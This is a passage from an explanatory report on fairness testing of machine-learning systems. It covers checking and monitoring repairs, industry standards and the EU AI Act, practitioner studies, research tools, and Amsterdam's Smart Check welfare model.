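- **Decision thresholds.** The bank might require a score of 60 in branches and 65 online, where younger people are more likely to apply. The tester keeps the scores the same and applies one threshold to everyone. If the gap between age groups disappears, the thresholds caused it.

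Research on these parts is thin. Chen and colleagues had found none by spring 2023, and it is unclear whether that gap has since closed. Newer tools still concentrate on data and models. *FairLint-DL* (2026), for example, lets a developer check a data set from the code editor before training the final model, and traces bias to particular layers and neurons in a neural network. Akash and colleagues tested six programs that contain hand-written rules instead of learned models, but these are small benchmarks, not the forms and databases of a working system.

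Parfait-ML comes close to testing a library, and Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues intended it partly for library maintainers. One version of its search favoured settings that ran new parts of the library's code, but it was no better at finding bias than the version that used no code information. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suggest that the bias came from poor settings, which users choose and libraries allow, rather than from coding mistakes. That is plausible for five mature algorithms, but the result does not rule out faults in the library, because running a line of code does not show that it is correct.

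### How to check a repair

A repair can appear to work by chance, so the bank should test it on applicants whose records were not used to find or fix the fault. In experiments on the German credit data, Parfait-ML reduced a random forest's gap in true positive rates from 11.6 percentage points to 0.1 and raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 78.1%. But the tool chose the settings and measured the result on the same 250 records. If those included 50 creditworthy women and 125 creditworthy men, with about 90% of each group approved, the gap would have a standard error of about five points, and the best of many settings could show almost no gap by luck.

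The bank should also compare the old and repaired versions across several training runs, using the same seeds for both, because a single run can be misleading.

Overall accuracy may not reveal that a model is useless. On the same German data, Parfait-ML's settings for two other algorithms each gave an accuracy of 70.4% and a gap of exactly zero. A model that approved everyone would score about the same, because 70% of the people in the data are good risks. The default settings scored 62.8% and 66.0%, so approving everyone would count as an improvement in both accuracy and fairness.

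Akash and colleagues found a similar problem when they retrained networks on discriminatory instances, a common repair. Eight of the 44 retrained networks had an F1 score of 0.00, which means they correctly identified practically nobody with the favourable outcome. Their accuracy was still 76% or 88%, because most people in the data did not have that outcome. In three of these networks, retraining had apparently removed at least 70% of the discriminatory instances.

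A repair can also close a gap by harming someone. Suppose the bank considers three repairs and measures the approval rate among creditworthy applicants:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Repair A | 89% | 90% | 1 point |
| Repair B | 85% | 86% | 1 point |
| Repair C | 79% | 80% | 1 point |

All three would meet a five-point tolerance, but only repair A helps women without harming men. Repair C harms both groups, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls levelling down. The paper attributes this to measuring fairness only by the difference between groups. Earlier research had found the same effect in image and language tasks. Chen and Li (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, instead found a pattern like repair B, where the disadvantaged group gained and the other lost. When they applied the best available method only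 to the disadvantaged group, it showed potential to help that group without harming the other or reducing overall performance. The bank should therefore report each group's rates before and after a repair, and set a minimum for each group, as its requirement does.

Testing after a repair should also measure groups that the repair did not target, because the harm may move to them. This happened in Amsterdam's pilot of a model for checking welfare applications, where new biases appeared after developers had reduced the original ones. Finally, the tester should check that the model still responds to relevant factors. If a higher income no longer improves a loan applicant's chances, the repair has probably removed too much.

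### Monitoring after release

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists monitoring as the step after repair. Monitoring is difficult for the bank because its requirement depends on whether applicants can repay over two years. If the bank approves a loan in January 2027, it will not know the outcome until January 2029, and it will never learn whether refused applicants could have repaid.

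The bank can check some signs of trouble at once, such as approval rates, unfinished applications, missing fields, and how often loan officers overrule the system, broken down by group. Missed payments in the first six months can also be an early measure, if past loans show that they predict later default equally well in each group. To learn about refused applicants, the bank could approve a small random sample of those just below the threshold. This gives better evidence than guessing, but some of those borrowers may be left with debts they cannot pay.

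The bank may not know applicants' race or be allowed to ask for it. It could estimate race from names and addresses, but mistakes in those estimates make gaps between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the estimates are right 80% of the time for each, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6. A voluntary survey avoids this problem, although the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

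When the gap changes, the tester should first rerun the stored test cases from the release. If the results differ by more than the usual run-to-run variance, something in the system has changed. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be drift, meaning a change in who applies or in how applicants' circumstances relate to repayment. The old test cases cannot show how fair the system is for the new applicants, so the tester has to draw a new sample.

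The bank should repeat the full fairness test after every change to the model, its settings, the library, the forms or the thresholds. Between changes, it needs an alarm that allows for repeated checking, such as the betting method described earlier. The bank could set the alarm to go off when there is strong evidence that the gap in approval rates has grown by more than three points since release.

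An alarm should trigger a full retest before anyone concludes that the model is unfair, because approval rates can change for reasons the requirement allows. If the model fails the retest, the bank can return to an earlier model only if that model passes the test on the new applicants. Otherwise, staff may have to decide the affected applications until a repair is ready.

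## What guidance exists for testing machine-learning systems in industry?

A bank that wants to test its loan system for fairness can draw on a certification syllabus for testers, several international specifications, a Japanese quality guideline and the EU's AI Act. Only the AI Act is law, and the others apply if the bank adopts them or agrees to them in a contract. They largely agree on the process, for example that the training data should be tested as well as the model, but they leave most of the decisions in a fairness requirement to the team.

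### The ISTQB syllabus

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, released version 2.0 of its AI testing syllabus in April 2026. The new version cut the recommended training from four days to three and added material on language models. The syllabus sets out what testers have to know for an exam, not requirements that a system could comply with.

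Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, give four reasons for testing AI systems statistically:

- The same input may not always produce the same output, so one wrong answer reveals little about the whole system.
- Training data never exactly match the conditions of use, so testers need a large enough sample from those conditions.
- Biased data can lead to confident but wrong predictions, and testers need tools such as confidence intervals to measure the effect.
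- Regulated industries often have to show with high confidence that a system meets a safety or fairness threshold.

The syllabus also offers several ways to address the oracle problem. A tester can set limits for acceptable outputs, such as a self-driving car's maximum stopping distance, ask experts what the result should be, or use another model to evaluate the outputs. The tester can also compare outputs, either by metamorphic testing or by back-to-back testing, which runs the same inputs through the system and a separate version of it.

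Back-to-back testing can miss unfairness that both systems share. If a bank compares its new loan model with its old one, and both learned from the same biased decisions, they may unfairly refuse the same applicants. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues warn that two versions with shared software may share a defect. The same warning applies to shared training data.

Ordinary software testing moves through levels, from single components to the finished system. The syllabus adds two levels for machine learning. Input data testing covers the training data and the data the system receives in use, and model testing covers the trained model. The ordinary levels still apply. At the system level, for example, testers check that the model still performs well inside the finished product, especially if developers have compressed the model. The bank should repeat its fairness test at this level, because compression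 reversed a verdict in the employment task that Zhang and Chu studied.

### Bias testing in the syllabus

Dussa-Zieger and colleagues define bias as non-random, unfair differences in treatment based on attributes such as gender, age or race. They advise testers to review how the data were collected and labelled, plot the data to look for imbalances, and check the code for mishandled sensitive attributes before running the model. Testers then run the model on a representative data set known to be unbiased and look for statistically significant differences between groups. The bank may not have such a data set, because its record of who is creditworthy may reflect past discrimination.

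The syllabus also describes a "disparate impact analysis". The tester creates versions of a case that differ only in a sensitive attribute, runs the model on them, and repeats this with enough cases to tell whether the attribute changes the results. This is a test for causal fairness, so a loan model that never receives the applicant's sex will always pass, even if it has a disparate impact in the legal sense. Testers and lawyers should therefore agree on what the term means before discussing a result.

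The syllabus includes a table of sample acceptance criteria, one of which requires that an automated prison sentencing system not discriminate between racial groups "based on the specified fairness metric". Several other criteria include numbers, such as 95% accuracy for an image recognition system or half a second to shut down a production line. The fairness criterion includes neither a particular metric nor a tolerance, so the team has to supply both.

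Candidates for the certificate must be able to apply metamorphic testing, but they only have to explain how to test for bias, so a certified tester may never have run a fairness test.

### Sample sizes in the syllabus

The syllabus is more specific about how many cases to test. Its main example is a requirement for 98% accuracy, with a margin of error of four percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula assumes the accuracy that would need the most cases, which is 50%:

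n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.04² = 600.25, or 601 test cases

The model passes if it gets at least 589 of the 601 right, which is 98%. This rule doesn't account for the margin of error. A model with a true accuracy of 97.5% would pass about a quarter of the time, and a model at exactly 98% would fail about 42% of the time.

A fairness test needs more cases because it compares groups. With 601 applicants in each of two groups, the margin of error for the gap between their approval rates could be as large as 5.7 points. The bank would need 1,201 applicants in each group to keep the margin within four points whatever the approval rates.

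Dussa-Zieger and colleagues add that testers can stop early if accuracy stays high, and that about 170 cases are enough in this example, but they do not show how they reached that figure. The usual formula gives only 48 cases for an accuracy of 98%, but it does not allow for repeated checking. A team that wants to stop early should choose a sequential test and calculate its own limits.

For safety-critical systems, their example is 99% reliability with 95% confidence, which requires 299 cases, all of which must pass. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 299 with probability 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5%. The bank could use 299 randomly chosen applications to check that changing the applicant's sex affects fewer than 1% of a deterministic model's decisions.

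These numbers all describe one trained model. The syllabus mentions the risk that teams misread results because learning is stochastic, but its remedy is the same method of testing a model on many cases, which cannot show how much the gap would change if the model were trained again. It does treat an updated model as a new system that needs new tests.

### ISO/IEC's specifications for testing AI

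ISO and IEC publish technical specifications on subjects that are still developing or that do not yet have enough agreement for a full standard. Following one is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to comply must meet every requirement that contains the word "shall".

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), or TS 42119-2, applies an existing series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers must follow the test processes and documentation rules in that series. They choose what to test according to risk:

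1. They identify what could go wrong in the data, the model, its inputs and outputs, or the development process.
2. They estimate how likely each problem is and how serious its consequences would be, and rank the problems.
3. They decide how to treat each one, for example with a certain level or type of test.

The bank could test the training data and then the model if the model might refuse too many creditworthy women, or test the application form if the form might reject certain surnames. Like the ISTQB syllabus, the specification adds separate test levels for data and models, and both levels apply to each model in a system. The team also has to repeat the initial model tests periodically after release.

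Risk-based testing depends on whose losses the team counts. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it may lose a little interest while the applicant loses a home. The specification also allows a team to accept a risk instead of testing for it. However, its stakeholders include anyone a decision can affect, so the bank has good reason to estimate the harm to applicants separately from its own losses.

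The forerunner of this specification was ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), or TR 29119-11. It is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. It introduces testers new to AI to methods such as metamorphic and back-to-back testing, and ISO/IEC still offers it for free.

The report defines bias as the distance between a model's prediction and "a desired fair prediction", so the tester must already know the fair answer. The 2025 specification defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of people, groups or objects. A tester can measure such a difference without knowing the fair answer, but the definition also covers justified differences. For example, a bank that approves creditworthy applicants more often than others is biased under this definition. A team must add its own fairness requirement before it can use either definition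 as a test oracle.

### ISO/IEC's specification on unwanted bias

ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers fairness in much more detail. Its final draft, which national bodies voted on between June and September 2024, requires an organisation to set its tolerances before it evaluates the system. The organisation must justify its acceptance criteria and use numbers for any that concern the system's outputs, such as an upper limit on the false positive rate. If the system is more often correct for one group than another, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why.

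The organisation must examine the training data, test the model and then test the whole system, because a form or screen can introduce bias that isn't in the model. It must also try extreme inputs for each group at risk. For the bank, this could mean testing very high and very low incomes for both women and men.

Testers need to know who belongs to which group, even if the model does not use that information. The draft gives the example of a credit-risk system whose developers exclude gender and related features from training. They can still collect gender separately and use it only for testing.

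The specification also covers purchases. A supplier must disclose aspects of its system that may affect bias, such as how it chose the algorithm and its settings. If it withholds anything, it must disclose how much it withheld and justify doing so. A bank that rents a model could put these duties into its contract.

The draft refers to ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), a technical report on bias, for the choice of metric. The organisation has to choose suitable metrics and record its reasons. The required comparison between groups is about correctness, so measures such as equal opportunity suit it better than statistical parity does. This comparison cannot reveal label bias in the bank's records.

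In its advice on repairs, the draft also states that raising a decision threshold tends to give more people a positive outcome. This is true if the bank approves applicants whose risk score is below the threshold, but raising the threshold reduces approvals if the bank approves those whose credit score is above it.

### Japan's guideline and Google's checklist

The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), makes fairness one of three main qualities of a machine-learning component, along with safety and performance, whereas ISO/IEC 25059 mentions it only in a note. AIST reasons that developers of conventional software can mostly settle fairness at the design stage, but a machine-learning component learns part of its behaviour from data, so a fair design does not guarantee a fair component.

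AIST sorts the goals for these qualities into levels. Safety has seven, from risks to many lives down to small losses of profit, and performance has three. A team can also choose how strict its fairness criterion is. The bank could require only that its developers not treat women and men differently on purpose or, more strictly, that there be no statistical difference between them or that the algorithm guarantee the same treatment. AIST intends clients to use the guideline in contracts, so the bank could specify one of these criteria to a supplier.

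The guideline treats some differences between groups as safety issues instead of fairness issues. Protective equipment, for example, has to be safe for people of every sex and build. If this were a fairness requirement, a manufacturer could meet it by making the equipment less safe for the people it protected best. Developers can cause the same kind of levelling down when they repair an unfair model.

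Under AIST's guideline, each project decides in advance what kind of fairness is socially just. The second English edition, from 2022, applies only to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. AIST published a fourth edition in Japanese in December 2023, and its foreword lets companies decide whether to adopt the guideline.

Some technology companies wrote their own guidance before these documents appeared. In 2017 Eric Breck and colleagues at Google published *The ML Test Score*, a checklist of 28 tests, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earned half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score was the lowest of the four totals, so a team could not make up for poor monitoring with good data tests.

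The checklist showed early on that fairness can be part of routine testing. Two of its model tests concerned fairness. One checked the model's quality on important subsets of the data, and the other checked whether it served different groups of people well. But a team could skip both and still score 5 out of 7, a score that Breck and colleagues considered appropriate for mission-critical systems.

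### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If the bank develops its own loan system, it has the duties of a provider. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce any such biases they identify. The data must also be sufficiently representative and suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

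Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found that a model's settings can also widen the gap between groups, so examining the data is not enough to show that a system is fair. Article 9 requires providers to test the system itself before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but the Act does not specify which metric or threshold to use. Providers must also monitor how the system performs after release.

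Testers often lack data on ethnicity or health. Under strict conditions, the Act allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough.

The duties for credit scoring were originally due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Existing discrimination laws apply in the meantime.

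European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The same bodies adopted ISO/IEC TS 12791 in November 2024, but following it does not create this presumption because it is a technical specification. The bank can use it as evidence of careful work, but not as proof of compliance.

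### What the documents leave to the team

| | Dussa-Zieger and colleagues (ISTQB) | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | ISO/IEC TS 12791 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Certification syllabus | Voluntary specification | Voluntary specification | Law |
| Definition of fairness | Team specifies the metric | Defines bias as a systematic difference in treatment | Team chooses metrics and records its reasons | Refers to prohibited discrimination and harm to rights |
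| Tolerance | No figure for fairness | Depends on the intended use | Team sets it before evaluation | Provider sets thresholds before testing |
| Sample size | 601 or 299 cases in examples that do not concern fairness | Team chooses test techniques by risk | Representative test data, no number | Sufficiently representative data, no number |
| Repeated runs | Fresh tests after an update, no number of trainings | Team chooses test approaches by risk | Team decides when to repeat its tests | No number |
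| Monitoring | Tests for changes in the data or in what counts as correct | Periodic repeat of model tests | Ongoing checks and logs | Monitoring plan after release |

None of these documents prescribes one fairness metric for every system, which is sensible because the common definitions conflict and the best choice depends on the decision. But a certificate or claim of compliance should not replace the bank's own fairness requirement.

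The team also has to decide whether to require evidence of bias to fail a system or evidence of fairness to pass it. The bias tests in the syllabus look for statistically significant differences, so a bank could pass them by testing too few people. The bank can prevent this by specifying an equivalence test in the test plan that TS 12791 requires.

Neither the syllabus nor the testing clauses of TS 12791 specify how many times to train a model. A bank could therefore follow the guidance and still be misled by a single training run, as in the study by Qian and colleagues. To make a claim about its training process, the bank has to state in its plan how many models it will train and how it will combine their results.

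TS 12791 requires organisations to check how well their data cover relevant subgroups, including combinations such as older women, but it sets no minimum subgroup size. The bank therefore has to decide how many people it needs in each group and what to do when it cannot find enough. It also has to allow for false alarms when it compares many groups at once.

Finally, someone has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. The final draft of TS 12791 requires the organisation to declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and requires those stakeholders to indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. It does not specify whether the bank may release the system if they are not.

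## What do software teams do in practice?

Interviews and surveys from 2023 to 2025 suggest that few teams write down the choices that the standards leave to them. More often, they check whether their data are balanced, look at overall accuracy, and correct unfair behaviour after someone notices it.

### Four AI projects at one company

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* looks most closely at fairness testing itself. In June and July 2024, Ronnie de Souza Santos and three co-authors interviewed 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees: nine data scientists, four designers, four testers, three programmers, a researcher and a manager. The study covered four projects: a translator from sign language to Portuguese text, prediction models for the energy industry, a use of language models in education, and facial recognition. The translator doesn't approve or reject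 people, so a fairness test would compare error rates, such as how often it misreads signers with reduced mobility and how often it misreads other signers.

The interviewees described testing three things: whether the system worked for different kinds of people, whether the model gave consistent results on new data, and whether the training data represented each group. Chen and colleagues' definition of fairness testing requires running the system, so it excludes the check on training data. A model can also give consistent results on new data while always performing worse for one group. Several interviewees said they had not thoroughly tested their models under large changes in the data, such as different lighting.

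Their methods were ad hoc, without formal guidelines:

- They tested the model, adjusted it and tested it again, often after feedback from users or the customer.
- They altered or invented data. One interviewee described editing images to change people's shirts, positions and hands, and another described adding synthetic data with different lighting and noise.
- They calculated accuracy, precision and recall, and sometimes ran A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a system.
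- They used generative models to create examples of people missing from the data, and GPT models to look for patterns of exclusion.

Some of these methods improve a model more than they test it. If a team uses the same image generator for its training and test data, a good result may show only that the model recognises that generator's images of a group. A team can learn little about fairness from accuracy and recall unless it compares them across groups. No one in the paper's interview extracts mentions a tolerance, a confidence interval or training the same model several times.

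The researchers grouped the obstacles into five categories. Data were unbalanced or included too few people from some groups. Pressure to release quickly left little time for analysis. Teams lacked suitable tools and clear measures. Many teams also lacked diversity or knowledge of fairness. The models were hard to explain and sometimes produced meaningless answers.

Data scientists and programmers did most of the fairness testing, so the people who build a model often test it too. Testers mainly helped to define scenarios. The researchers had planned to concentrate on testers, but widened the study when they found data scientists testing models, programmers writing unit tests and designers checking interfaces for bias. They attribute the testers' small role to methods that focus on data sets and models.

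The study did not measure how much time each role spent on testing, and it included more than twice as many data scientists as testers. The researchers used GPT-4 Omni to pick out relevant passages, then checked a random 20% of them against the transcripts. That check would reveal invented quotations but not passages the model had missed.

### How fairness competes with other goals

Other practitioners also report that more urgent work takes priority over fairness. *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering* (Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 117 practitioners, who compared fairness with six other qualities: accuracy, security and safety, reliability, performance, usability, and ease of maintenance and retraining. Respondents answered for the fields they knew best, and in most comparisons the majority considered fairness less important.

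The exceptions included law, where respondents rated fairness above accuracy, usability, performance and maintenance, and politics, where they rated it above usability and performance. In medicine, respondents rated fairness well below most other qualities. But only 14 people answered for the medical and scientific fields, and 17 for economics, finance, law and politics together. If nine of those 17 shared a view, the proportion of all such practitioners who held it could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 74%, even if the sample were random. The result for technical fields, such as computer vision, is more reliable because 65 people answered.

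Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people with experience in 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Six said their organisations did not document fairness requirements, and one of them explained that everything went through internal meetings. A tester who was not at those meetings has no documented requirement to test against. Other interviewees recorded requirements in project software, shared documents or ethics approval forms.

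A few interviewees measured fairness with statistical parity, equalized odds or similar definitions. Others inferred it from a model's overall accuracy, including one who said of a Covid-19 data set that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". Others did not measure it at all. Most put performance, deadlines or new features ahead of fairness, which one interviewee called "a cherry on top of the cake". But a few said fairness came first and they would delay a release for it.

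A data science manager's team had the most complete process. It used several group fairness measures and Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit, reported results by gender, age and region, and discussed fairness when planning each round of work. Yet the manager said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized". This is one person's experience, but it supports the case for a written requirement.

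Boufaied and colleagues conclude that most interviewees had an implicit understanding of fairness, but this may be too generous. One interviewee said at first that he had never heard of it and defined it only "after further discussion and guidance", so he may have learned part of his definition during the interview.

### Which practices teams say they use

In *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues asked practitioners to rate 28 practices from research papers on their effect on fairness, how often teams use them, and how much effort they take. The 155 valid responses were divided among three questionnaires, so each practice has only 47 to 56 ratings. Participants could complete more than one questionnaire, so fewer than 155 people may have taken part.

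The four practices that respondents rated most frequent all concern data preparation. They include balancing the data set, searching it for signs of discrimination, and transforming features. Respondents rated the automatic generation of fairness tests as average in frequency. They disagreed about how often teams use test oracles and mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to find causes of unfairness. They considered all three testing practices useful.

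Respondents thought that gathering fairness requirements through surveys, interviews and focus groups was among the most effective practices, but it was also among those that took the most effort. This may help explain why so many teams start with the data they already have.

These ratings are opinions about practices, not measurements of their effects. The questionnaire described each practice as a way to improve fairness and gave an example of its use, and none of the 28 received a low rating for impact. In experiments, however, Qian and colleagues found that one technique for reducing bias made it worse on average. Surprisingly, the four practices rated most common included multitask learning, a specialised technique that respondents placed in the highest group for effort. Some respondents may have understood the term in a broader or simpler sense.

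### What the samples can support

| Study | Participants | Recruitment | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* | 22 people on four projects | One company | How these teams tested, and what hindered them |
| Ferrara and colleagues | 117 people | Prolific, an online research platform; fairness experience required | How people with such experience compare fairness with other qualities |
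| Voria and colleagues | 155 responses | Prolific; machine-learning experience required | Opinions about practices |
| Boufaied and colleagues | 26 people, including nine researchers or academics | LinkedIn and personal contacts | The range of ways people handle fairness requirements |

The studies all found that teams pay most attention to data, and three also found that teams usually put other goals ahead of fairness. The studies differ on how much practitioners know about fairness. In the survey by Ferrara and colleagues, 86 of the 117 respondents said they had used at least one kind of formal fairness definition, and at least 60% reported some experience with each of five fairness toolkits. The interview studies found much more confusion and little use of such tools.

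Part of the difference comes from selection, because the survey excluded 32 people who had never worked on a project where fairness was critical. The format probably matters too, because ticking the name of a toolkit or definition is easier than explaining it to an interviewer. One professor in the 2025 interviews knew how to compare false positive rates between groups, but also named the F1-score, an overall performance measure, as a main measure of fairness.

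The four agreeing studies are also less independent than their number suggests. The two interview studies share an author, and the two surveys come from the same laboratory at the University of Salerno. Recruitment can also be hard. In *Navigating Fairness*, a separate study of 22 practitioners, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024) attracted only three people with their first appeal. They found the other 19 after offering a gift card worth 50 Australian dollars, and accepted only people who had dealt with a fairness problem at work. Such samples probably overstate how much attention the average team gives to fairness.

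No study in the table observed people testing or measuring the fairness of their products. The interviews at the South American company come closest, because the researchers also compared what people said with test plans and internal documents.

### Fairness debt

Some researchers describe neglected fairness work as a debt, similar to technical debt, which is the extra work a team takes on later by choosing a quick solution now. *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues, 2024) defines fairness debt as design, implementation or management decisions that bring short-term benefits but make later corrections costly or impractical, with serious effects on society. Teams repay it by auditing algorithms, improving data, training staff and becoming more diverse.

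Suppose the bank saves two weeks by storing only each applicant's current job. The principal of this technical debt is the cost of redesigning the database, which grows as more programs come to depend on it. In the earlier example, this fault accounted for seven percentage points of the gap in approval rates between creditworthy women and men. If 20,000 creditworthy women apply each year and men's approval rate stays the same, the bank wrongly refuses about 1,400 more women for every year it delays the redesign.

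Unlike technical debt, which usually slows later work by the team that took the shortcut, fairness debt in this example does most of its harm to the applicants, so the bank has less reason to fix it. Repairing the database also doesn't compensate the women the bank has already refused.

If the idea is right, the same fairness bug should cost more to fix after release than during design, and projects with more recorded shortcuts should have more fairness bugs later. A team could test both predictions by keeping a list of known shortcuts, with the date, the groups at risk and the estimated cost of repair for each, and comparing it with later test results.

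de Souza Santos and colleagues did not test these predictions. They asked how people notice and correct bias, and recorded no repair costs. Their interviewees noticed bias when results did not match reality or when a model worked better for some groups. One realised the importance of diversity when a model recognised only actions performed by white people. Their remedies ranged from collecting more varied data to what one person called "crisis management", which meant telling users clearly that a solution was on its way. The paper has the same dates, projects and number of interviews as *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, so it almost certainly reports the same fieldwork, although the two papers' participant tables differ slightly. For now, fairness debt is a useful name for a record of postponed work, but there is little evidence about how such debt grows.

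### Why research tools rarely reach teams

Researchers have published dozens of tools, but many are hard to get working, which may explain why interviewees reported a lack of them. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried to install and use 41 tools from the survey by Chen and colleagues, allowing two hours for each, as a professional tester might. Only five passed: LTDD, Fairea, scikit-fairness, FairRepair and RULER. Others failed because of outdated programming languages, conflicts between software packages, broken links or poor instructions.

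The five tools that passed would not meet most testers' needs. LTDD and FairRepair mainly repair data or models, and Fairea compares repair methods. Scikit-fairness measures fairness more generally, and RULER generates test inputs for neural networks. Themis, Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG, the generators behind much of the research on discriminatory instances, did not pass.

Two hours is a reasonable limit for a first look, but a tool can fail this test and still be useful in industry. IBM's AI Fairness 360 failed, yet 70 of the 117 practitioners Ferrara and colleagues surveyed reported some experience with it. A company that needs a tool may give an engineer several days to make it work. The result shows that most research tools are hard to try, which matters most for teams short of time.

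Large companies can build their own fairness tools, such as the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT), which Sriram Vasudevan and Krishnaram Kenthapadi described in 2020. Nguyen and colleagues list it as a tool for examining and reducing bias in training data, training programs and models. Vasudevan also worked on the corrected permutation test by DiCiccio and colleagues, so LinkedIn contributed statistical methods as well as software. LiFT was not among the five tools that passed the two-hour test in 2024, but LinkedIn's staff could ask the people who built it for help. A published toolkit shows what a company can measure, but not how often its teams run the tests or whether a failed test stops a release.

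### A chatbot for testers

*Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) presents a chatbot meant to make fairness testing easier for testers who know little about machine learning. The chatbot searches a collection of fairness research and passes relevant extracts to a ChatGPT or Gemini model, which writes the answer. It can list possible sources of bias in a system from a description, review a test plan for missing groups or situations, and write charters for exploratory testing, which are short briefs on what to investigate that don't prescribe every step.

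Bita's developers tried it on two systems. For a sign language translator, also one of the four projects in the 2024 interviews, Bita suggested testing regional dialects, older signers and different signing speeds. For a "smart lipstick" application, it suggested testing different skin tones, asymmetrical faces, users with limited motor control, and varied lighting and cameras. These suggestions are sensible, and interviewees at the South American company said lighting was one of the conditions they had not tested thoroughly.

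However, Bita only proposes tests. The tester still has to choose a measure and tolerance, find enough people and run the system. Bita's advice can also be very general. In one example conversation in the paper, the user discusses a loan approval system and then asks Bita to review a test plan. Bita comments on an appointment scheduling system instead, possibly because the plan described one. It recommends checking for differences by age, gender or language preference, but doesn't say how many people to test or how large a difference would matter.

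The evaluation is also weak. The developers used a fixed set of prompts, and no professional testers took part. In their comparison with existing tools, only Bita met all six criteria, but two of these, a conversational interface and answers drawn from fairness research, are features of Bita's own design. The comparison's figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, 39 of 42 existing tools detect bias and 14 evaluate tests, but the table lists 41 existing tools, of which 22 detect bias and none evaluates tests.

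Johnson and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan to study Bita with practitioners. A useful trial would give testers a system with known fairness bugs and have some use Bita, some use an ordinary chatbot, and some use neither. The researchers could then compare how many of the bugs each group found and how much time each group spent on false leads.

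## Does passing a fairness test show that a system is fair?

A pass shows that a system met one fairness requirement for the people and conditions in the test. Amsterdam tested a welfare model much more thoroughly than the teams in the interview studies tested their systems. After a correction, the model met the city's main aim, but in live use the following year it appeared to be unfair in the opposite direction.

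### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to pick out the welfare applications that staff should investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Investigators could demand bank records or visit people at home, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

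Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later examined the model. Lighthouse Reports published their methods and figures in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and gave them the totals for each group.

The city's fairness measure was the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Officials chose it because a needless investigation harms the applicant, and they wanted groups to bear that burden equally. For the first version of the model, the choice of measure made a large difference:

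| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, which divides a group's wrongful flags by its total number of applicants, the model was about 1.3 times as likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant as a Dutch one. But among applicants labelled not worth investigating, those who were non-Dutch were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. The ratios differ because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had that label, compared with 53% of the Dutch. Dividing by the whole group makes a group with a smaller share of such applicants look better treated. The city's measure also depends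 on the investigators' labels, which may have been biased.

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of people of Western nationality, and men at a rate 14% higher than women. The city also measured wrongful flags by its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

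The data scientists corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applicants who had been worth investigating, they gave more weight to those of Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse for applicants who had not been worth investigating. After retraining, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, so the project continued.

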